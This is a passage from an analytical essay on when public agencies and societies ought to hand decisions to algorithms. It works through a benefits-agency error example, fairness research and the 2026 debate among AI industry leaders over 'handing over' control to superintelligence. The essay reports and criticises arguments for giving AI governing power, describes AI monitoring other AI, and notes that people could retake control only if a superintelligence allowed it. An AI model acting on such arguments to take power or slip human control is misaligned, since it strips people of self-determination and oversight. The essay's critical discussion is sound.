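This argument therefore provides little support for requiring a human decision in each case. The agency could meet most of Lazar's requirements by publishing its rules, data and test results, showing who authorized them, and giving people a way to challenge decisions and replace those in charge. Appeals to a human would help reveal faults, but they could not legitimize an agency that kept its rules secret, whether software or caseworkers applied them.

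### A well-calibrated machine

Article 22 of the GDPR grants a limited right to a human decision. Huq proposes replacing such rights with a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. At a minimum, the system would have to use sound data and meet normal standards of performance. It would also have to respect due process, privacy and equality.

Huq tests this against a case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. No one discovered the mistake until a conscientious official looked into it. He answers that what matters is whether the system was flawed, and that one error does not prove it was. Criminal courts also accept some wrongful convictions by requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt instead of certainty.

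He adds that people with bad cases appeal too. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives the example of wealthy parents who object to low grades that their children deserved. If human reviewers raise some of those grades, errors may increase.

The same could happen with the agency's older algorithm, which wrongly suspended 6,000 payments and rightly suspended 24,000. Suppose that 5% of the wrongly suspended people appeal, because many are ill or don't understand the letter, while 25% of the rightly suspended people do. The agency then gets 300 justified appeals and 6,000 unjustified ones. If officials accept 90% of the justified appeals and 5% of the unjustified ones, they correct 270 mistakes and make 300 new ones. If twice as many of the wrongly suspended people appealed, the officials would correct 540 mistakes, so helping people to appeal could matter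 as much as training the officials.

Huq is right that fixing a faulty system helps many more people than correcting one file. But a well-calibrated system can still be wrong about Taylor, and its good record in other cases doesn't cancel what the agency owes her. We accept that trials will convict some innocent people, but we still think a prisoner who can prove his innocence should be released. Taylor needs someone with the power to correct her record, even if the agency also needs to improve its software.

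### Feeling wronged and being wronged

Many people feel there is something unfair about a machine deciding their case. In a 2018 study by Reuben Binns and colleagues, which Huq cites, some participants objected in principle to an algorithm making an important decision from past data. The way a decision was explained made little difference unless participants could compare several kinds of explanation.

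Reactions also depend on the task. Min Kyung Lee (2018) described workplace decisions to online participants, telling some that a manager had made them and others that an algorithm had. Participants considered the manager and the algorithm equally fair at assigning and scheduling work, but thought the algorithm less fair at hiring and evaluating people.

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia report experiments in which people rated human judges as fairer than AI judges. The gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing or gave a decision people could understand. This difference seemed to come mostly from participants' beliefs about how accurate and thorough the judge would be, rather than from an insistence on a human. So some people who ask for a human may really want their case considered carefully, whether by a person or a machine.

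People differ on whether they would rather deal with a human or a machine. According to Huq, users of the therapy chatbot Woebot find it easier to talk to because they don't feel judged, and he suspects that some welfare claimants would feel the same about a machine. Susienka cites a 2021 poll in which more than half of Europeans supported replacing some of their legislators with AI. In Flint, Michigan, public pressure favored human judgment. In 2018 the city gave up a highly effective program for predicting which homes had dangerous water pipes, and after it returned to human judgment it found far fewer of those pipes.

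Feeling wronged is neither necessary nor sufficient for being wronged. The Black patients whom the hospital algorithm passed over had serious grounds for complaint, although most of them could not have known it. A man who loses a fair hearing may feel bitter for years without having any grounds for complaint. Still, an agency should take such feelings seriously because they are distressing and can reveal something its error rates leave out. Huq also cites research by Tom Tyler linking the chance to be heard with later obedience to the law, though other researchers have recently challenged this evidence.

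The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that the public, which now prefers human decisions, may eventually demand decisions by AI. If that happens, people will probably feel less insulted when no human reads their file, but they will still need someone who can correct a false record or accept an excuse that the rules don't cover.

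## When do the gains justify giving up human intervention?

The benefits agency's algorithm makes 12,000 mistakes a year, 8,000 fewer than its caseworkers did. But claimants suffer most from the mistakes that nobody corrects, so the agency also has to compare how easily people can get the algorithm's mistakes and the caseworkers' mistakes corrected.

### Counting the mistakes that remain

If appeals correct half of the caseworkers' 20,000 mistakes, 10,000 remain. Correcting the same share of the algorithm's 12,000 mistakes would leave 6,000. But the algorithm's decisions may be harder to appeal, because claimants have no caseworker to phone and officials can't always tell what went wrong. If appeals correct only a fifth of its mistakes, 9,600 remain, slightly fewer than with caseworkers.

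If appeals correct a share r of the algorithm's mistakes, 12,000(1 − r) remain. That equals the caseworkers' 10,000 when r = 1 − 10,000/12,000, or one-sixth. The correction rate could therefore fall from one-half to just above one-sixth, and the agency would still leave fewer mistakes uncorrected than it used to.

This break-even rate depends heavily on the share c of the caseworkers' mistakes that appeals previously corrected. The algorithm does better only if r is greater than 1 − (5/3)(1 − c), where 5/3 is the ratio of 20,000 to 12,000.

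| Caseworkers' mistakes that appeals correct | Mistakes left | Share of the algorithm's mistakes that appeals must correct to match this |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 12,000 | None |
| 50% | 10,000 | 17% |
| 70% | 6,000 | 50% |
| 90% | 2,000 | 83% |

An agency that already corrects nearly all its mistakes therefore has a weaker case for automating than one that ignores its claimants.

Claimants rarely appeal when the agency pays them too much, so these rates make more sense for wrongful suspensions alone. If wrongful suspensions are half of all mistakes under both arrangements, there are 10,000 under the caseworkers and 6,000 under the algorithm, and the break-even rate is still one-sixth. That rate is low, but an agency could fall short of it. In the earlier example of review on request, the reviewer restored only 720 of the 6,000 wrongly suspended payments, or 12%. That would leave 5,280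 people wrongly suspended, compared with 5,000 under the caseworkers, even though the algorithm is much more accurate.

The count also leaves out how long a correction takes. Suppose an uncorrected suspension lasts 13 weeks, until the next review. If appeals against caseworkers take two weeks and succeed in half of the 10,000 cases, claimants lose 75,000 weeks of income in total. If appeals against the algorithm take 11 weeks and succeed in a fifth of the 6,000 cases, they lose 75,600 weeks. The algorithm leaves 200 fewer suspensions uncorrected, but claimants lose slightly more income.

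A count of mistakes treats a parent who loses her home the same as a man who borrows from his brother for a week. It also leaves out whether the remaining mistakes keep affecting the same people, whether anyone gave them reasons, and whether the agency could still manage without the algorithm. How much these things matter depends on how one thinks such choices should be made.

### Choosing whatever works best

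One approach is to choose the arrangement with the best results for people, and to value human intervention only as far as it improves those results. This is a form of consequentialism, the view that we should judge actions by their outcomes.

This approach has the great merit of considering the people who suffer when an institution refuses to delegate. If appeals correct half the mistakes under either arrangement, keeping the caseworkers leaves 4,000 more mistakes in place every year. An official who keeps the caseworkers to show respect for claimants has to defend that policy to those who lose income because of it, many of whom would probably rather get the right payment from a machine. The approach can also count delay, distress and lost skills as bad results, alongside errors.

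Elections are a hard case for the view that only results matter. Suppose software could interview every citizen, predict which government they would be happiest with after four years, and make better choices than the voters. On this view, the country should let the software appoint the government. Many people would refuse even if they trusted the prediction, because they think they have the right to choose, even if they choose badly.

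A consequentialist can answer that self-government is one of the good results. That may be right, but someone then has to decide how much it is worth compared with health or money. Two people who agree on every fact about the software could value self-government very differently and reach opposite conclusions, so the approach gives less guidance than it first seems to.

### Decisions that people have to make

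Another approach reserves certain decisions for people, however large the gains from automating them. Some decisions seem to matter partly because of who makes them. For example, even a perfect prediction that a patient would agree to surgery is not the same as her consent. The arguments about dignity in criminal sentencing have a similar basis.

A fixed rule also protects people against wrong calculations. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. A rule that lets a machine decide whenever it seems more reliable gives no protection when the machine fails unexpectedly. This is one reason to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, as Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to do in November 2024.

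Insisting on human judgment is hardest to defend where human decisions take away other people's freedom, because a court can hardly claim to be jailing people unnecessarily out of respect for them. In the bail simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, an algorithm could have reduced the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Even if a real system achieved only half that reduction, about 21 of every 100 people jailed under human judges would not have needed to be there.

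The court could soften the rule by giving defendants a right to a human decision and letting them waive it. They would have to choose before seeing either result. Otherwise each would pick the more lenient one, and the court would release more people than either the judge or the algorithm would alone. A waiver wouldn't work for some other decisions, such as appointing a government, because a citizen who is happy to leave that to software can't give up everyone else's vote.

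### Delegation that people can take back

A compromise is to permit delegation only while people can reverse it and someone remains answerable for it. The main advantage is that nobody has to know in advance how good the system is. The benefits agency could give the algorithm 20,000 of its 200,000 cases for a year, have experienced staff check a sample, and then extend or end the trial. Claimants would still have a named official who owed them an explanation.

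Many decisions are irreversible. An implanted defibrillator detects a dangerous heart rhythm and gives a shock within seconds, without anyone's approval. A self-driving car decides whether to brake for a child. If every delegated decision had to be reversible, we would have to ban both and go back to ambulances and human drivers, whose mistakes are just as permanent.

It makes more sense to require that the delegation itself be reversible. A city can withdraw a taxi company's permit and a manufacturer can recall a faulty device, even though neither can bring back someone who has died. For decisions with permanent effects, there should also be strong evidence beforehand that the machine is safer than the alternative. Ending the delegation also has to be possible in practice, and it may not be once an agency has dismissed nearly all its caseworkers.

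This compromise seems best for the benefits agency. If it kept ten reviewers, a quarter of the staff it would need to decide every case by hand, they could spend 32 minutes on each of the 30,000 suspensions before any payment stopped. The algorithm could continue the other payments by itself. The agency would save less money, but it would intervene where mistakes do the most damage and keep some people who know how to do the job.

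### The argument for handing over control

In November 2026 leaders of the AI industry argued in public about a much larger delegation. The question was whether humanity should eventually give decision-making power to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. On November 25, Mills (2026), in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, reported for the news site Axios that many people inside Anthropic thought it should give up some of this power. The argument Mills describes needs roughly these steps:

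1. At some point, machines will be demonstrably better than people at decisions that save lives, such as preventing disasters.
2. From then on, leaving those decisions to people will cost lives.
3. It is wrong to let people die if we can prevent it without giving up something of comparable importance.
4. Control over those decisions is not of comparable importance.
5. Therefore it will be wrong to refuse to hand them over.

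Supporters give the example of self-driving cars. They say that once statistics show these cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less or stop altogether. This argument is persuasive for cars, because about 40,000 people die on American roads in a typical year and few would think the pleasure of driving worth tens of thousands of lives.

The example also shows how much evidence the first step requires. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 5% chance of covering 250 million miles without killing anyone, so a company needs roughly that many miles without a death before it can be fairly confident that its cars are safer. Companies can gather this evidence because their cars make the same kind of trip millions of times and everyone agrees that a crash is bad. Handing over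 a government can't be tested this way, because a society can't repeat it millions of times and its members disagree about what would count as success.

A passenger in a self-driving car chooses the destination, and the city decides whether to allow the cars. People therefore give up very little control, which makes the fourth step plausible. It would be much less plausible if the system also decided where everyone should go.

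Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger, defends a more radical version. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes his suggestion that if we built a godlike AI and satisfied ourselves that it was "fully aligned," we could tell it to arrange the world as it saw fit. Alignment means that an AI's goals match what people want or ought to want. Teslo doubts that anyone could establish that an AI is fully aligned, and asks how most of humanity would ever have consented to the handover. Part of the problem is that "we" is ambiguous, since the engineers who test an AI might be satisfied when billions of other people are not.

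### Replies from self-determination

Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, criticized what he calls the "silent consensus" in a lecture at Harvard in October and then in an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026). The Harvard Crimson (2026), in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus”*, describes this consensus as the industry's expectation that AI will increasingly run companies and governments. Ball thinks people accept this because it seems inevitable, whether or not they think it is good. He rejects both the inevitability and what he calls "the forfeiture of human primacy." He points out that someone who held the consensus view five or ten years ago, if told what AI can do today, would have predicted far more unemployment than there is.

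That is useful evidence that handing over control isn't inevitable, but it doesn't rebut the ethical argument, since doing so could still be right. Ball also admits he could be wrong. If companies run entirely by AI begin to outcompete those run by people, he says, "many foundational tenets of liberalism may well have to go out the window."

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on November 22 that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Earlier that month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a bargain in which AI cures cancer but people "lose all agency and control and voice in the future" "a terrible sales pitch," according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic chief says claims that he wants humans to 'surrender' to AI* (2026). At a conference the same month, he also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea," according to Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against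 handing human control over to AI* (2026).

Altman's remark matters because, if people have a right to decide their own future, their refusal is itself a reason not to impose the bargain, however many lives it would save. If the bargain were only a bad sales pitch, it might still be right, since unpopular policies sometimes are. But a healthy majority that rejected it would also be deciding for cancer patients, who might gladly accept it. The replies quoted here don't include a way to weigh those patients' claims.

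We may not have to give up human control to get the benefit Altman's bargain offers, since we already let software help design drugs without letting it govern. People who favor handing over control need to explain why AI could not cure cancer under human direction.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, makes a different complaint, that the critics have no workable way to keep people in charge of a system far more capable than they are. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, hopes that people can stay in control by using AI to monitor other AI. Mowshowitz replies that this would require limiting the pace of progress, and that Barak does not know how to set or enforce such a limit. In Mowshowitz's view, the only plan better than a handover is not to build superintelligence.

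### Amodei's distinction

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected Axios's account the day it appeared. He wrote that it was "absurd" to suggest he believed people should surrender their free will to AI. He argued that neither efficiency nor security is a good enough reason to give up legitimacy or self-determination. He compared the question with old arguments about autocracy, according to Castro, and said that faster decisions would not justify giving up self-government. An Axios spokesperson said the outlet stood by its report.

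In *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*, Constantin (2026) reports that Amodei distinguishes between AI governing society and AI completing tasks. Amodei wrote that letting AI govern is "a terrible idea," but that his view of automating tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish, is "mixed." He thinks more autonomy for AI is clearly desirable in many such cases and will save many lives. But he would accept limits on how independently AI builds the next generation of AI, and he thinks companies may need to slow or stop some uses so that people can adapt to losing jobs.

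This is compatible with Amodei's best-known earlier remark. In a February interview with The New York Times, he said of decisions on which lives depend that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, which could refer to tasks such as driving. Mills also quotes him as saying that in many cases people will want to stay in charge, even if they make worse decisions. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is harder to reconcile with the distinction, because it describes a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans," and deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. However, Amodei offered this only as a possibility and said the AI's judgment could derive from human values.

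Observers disagree about whether Amodei's denial that he supports handover is sincere. Mowshowitz finds it consistent with Amodei's public statements over the years, and notes that Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, also rejects handover. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) argues that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and that other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit. Part of the disagreement is about wording. Axios's headline mentions surrendering free will, but its article mostly describes giving up some decision-making power. Mowshowitz points out that anyone who lets an AI agent write code does the latter.

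Even if Amodei is sincere, his distinction leaves out decisions like the benefits agency's. Suspending a payment for a missed appointment is a specific task that software can do from start to finish, but it also exercises state power over someone who can't choose another provider. An agency could automate 200,000 such decisions a year, one task at a time, without ever seeming to let AI govern.

Whether people can take the delegation back is a better test for these cases, because it does not require anyone to distinguish tasks from government. Self-driving taxis pass if the city can withdraw their permits and someone is accountable for crashes. The benefits algorithm passes if the agency keeps enough staff and an official who is accountable to claimants. Handing society to a superintelligence would almost certainly fail, since people could take control back only if it let them.

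*Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) argues that democratic control should begin with whether to build such a technology at all, a decision that the companies have made for everyone else. It cites a February interview in which Amodei suggested that legislatures might one day have a say in Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic's AI should behave. Amodei said he would not do this now because the legislative process is so slow. That sounds a little like putting efficiency before legitimacy. Amodei could rightly reply that a company can correct a bad rule in days while a legislature might take years, but people who favor strong leaders make the same argument against parliaments.

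### What the speakers stand to gain

All these executives work for companies that profit when people delegate more. OpenAI and Meta sell personal agents, and Anthropic sells Claude to businesses that want to automate their work. Ball says his essays give his own views rather than OpenAI's, but he leads a team there that studies how a free society can preserve individual rights and agency, as *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) explains.

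*Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic went public on November 19 and that its shares fell below their offering price on the day of the dispute. In the first report, Mills wrote that some AI leaders privately worry that talk of handing over decisions feeds a public backlash against AI. Rivals therefore had a commercial reason to present themselves as defenders of human control, and Amodei had one to deny that he opposed it.

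Amodei accused unnamed competitors of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning." He said they repeat slogans about human control without making different products. It is fair to challenge all of these companies on this, including Anthropic. Their statements about human control are weak evidence of what they will do, although their interests do not make their arguments wrong. Better evidence would be which actions each company's agents can take without approval, and whether that list grows when customers ask for more speed.

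### When small delegations add up

Decisions to delegate that are each reasonable on their own can together leave everyone worse off. Suppose 20 agencies can each save $2 million a year by replacing their caseworkers with software. Each agency that does so leaves fewer experienced caseworkers for any agency to hire in an emergency. Say this costs every agency, including the one that delegates, an average of $150,000 a year because breakdowns last longer. An agency that delegates gains $1.85 million whatever the others do, so all of them delegate. Each then saves $2 million but loses $3 million (20 times $150,000), which leaves it $1 million a year worse off than if none had delegated.

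Each agency has judged its own interests correctly, but it imposes $2.85 million of costs on the others that don't appear in its own accounts. A single government could solve the problem by requiring every agency to keep some trained staff, but competing companies or countries would have to agree to do this and check that everyone complied. The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe could begin this way without anyone wanting it.

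Earlier delegations can also make later ones look better than they are. Suppose the benefits agency keeps some caseworkers, but they get so little practice that their error rate rises from 10% to 14%. Over 200,000 cases, they would make 28,000 mistakes instead of 20,000. The algorithm's advantage would double from 8,000 fewer mistakes to 16,000, although the algorithm had not improved. A manager who compares it with these caseworkers will conclude that the agency should dismiss them. To avoid this, the agency would have to compare the algorithm with caseworkers who had enough practice and time.

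Competition may push organizations in the same direction. Mowshowitz quotes roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, who says it is easy to oppose handing over control in principle. But in roon's view, embracing AI has been the best predictor of success for decades, so organizations end up "giving more of oneself to it" whatever their original goals. This is only roon's impression, and successful organizations may have had more money to spend on AI. Still, it explains how an industry full of people who oppose handing over control might hand it over anyway.

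A large total is not bad in itself, but it becomes a problem when people can no longer go back or no longer understand the institutions that govern them. Automatic elevators cause neither problem. Cities once employed thousands of elevator operators, and almost everyone is content to press a button instead. Nobody needs to recover the operators' skill quickly, and elevators do not decide who may enter the building. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears a wider loss of understanding, in which within 5 to 20 years people "will just have no idea what is happening anymore" in finance, politics and science.

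Nobody can detect this by approving delegations one at a time. A legislature could instead ask each year what share of public decisions software makes, and how many of those decisions staff could take over within a month. Similarly, according to Mowshowitz, Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems, has called for governments to require reports on how far AI companies have automated their own research.

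### How experts rate the loss of human agency

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks from AI over the next five years. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read each other's reasons and revise their answers. The three rounds ran between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed them all.

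One of the 24 risks was "loss of human agency and autonomy." Its definition covers people delegating key decisions to AI and AI making decisions that reduce human control. It mentions that people might feel disempowered, lose the ability to shape a fulfilling life or become mentally weaker. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, and 127 claimed expertise in this one.

The experts did not place loss of agency among the five most severe risks, which were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. On average, they gave it a 5% to 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, assuming that governments and companies take practical, cost-effective precautions. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the global collapse of democracy. Five risks remained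 above 10% even with precautions, including concentration of power at 11%.

Even 5% is a high probability for harm on that scale. But Saeri and colleagues warn that risk specialists are not trained forecasters, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. The estimates summarize what these experts believed in late 2025, before people had the agents they use now.

The ranking may also understate the problem, because the study's scale suits sudden disasters better than slow changes. It has columns for deaths, money, civil rights and democratic norms, among other harms, but none for people gradually losing the ability to run their own lives. Five years may be too short for the effects of many small delegations to add up. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that security threats are easier to picture on their scale than gradual social change. Some harm from delegation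 could also fall under other headings, such as concentration of power.

The ranking of a related risk, overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it, depended on what experts were asked. They ranked it 20th for severity, but it came eighth when all of them could name the three risks that concerned them most. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may worry about risks outside their own field, or about harms that the severity scale misses.

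Experts considered AI users and the people affected by AI decisions the most vulnerable to nearly all the risks. They assigned most of the responsibility for prevention to governments, regulators, standards bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI. A claimant who can appeal her own suspension still has no say in how many other decisions her government delegates to algorithms.
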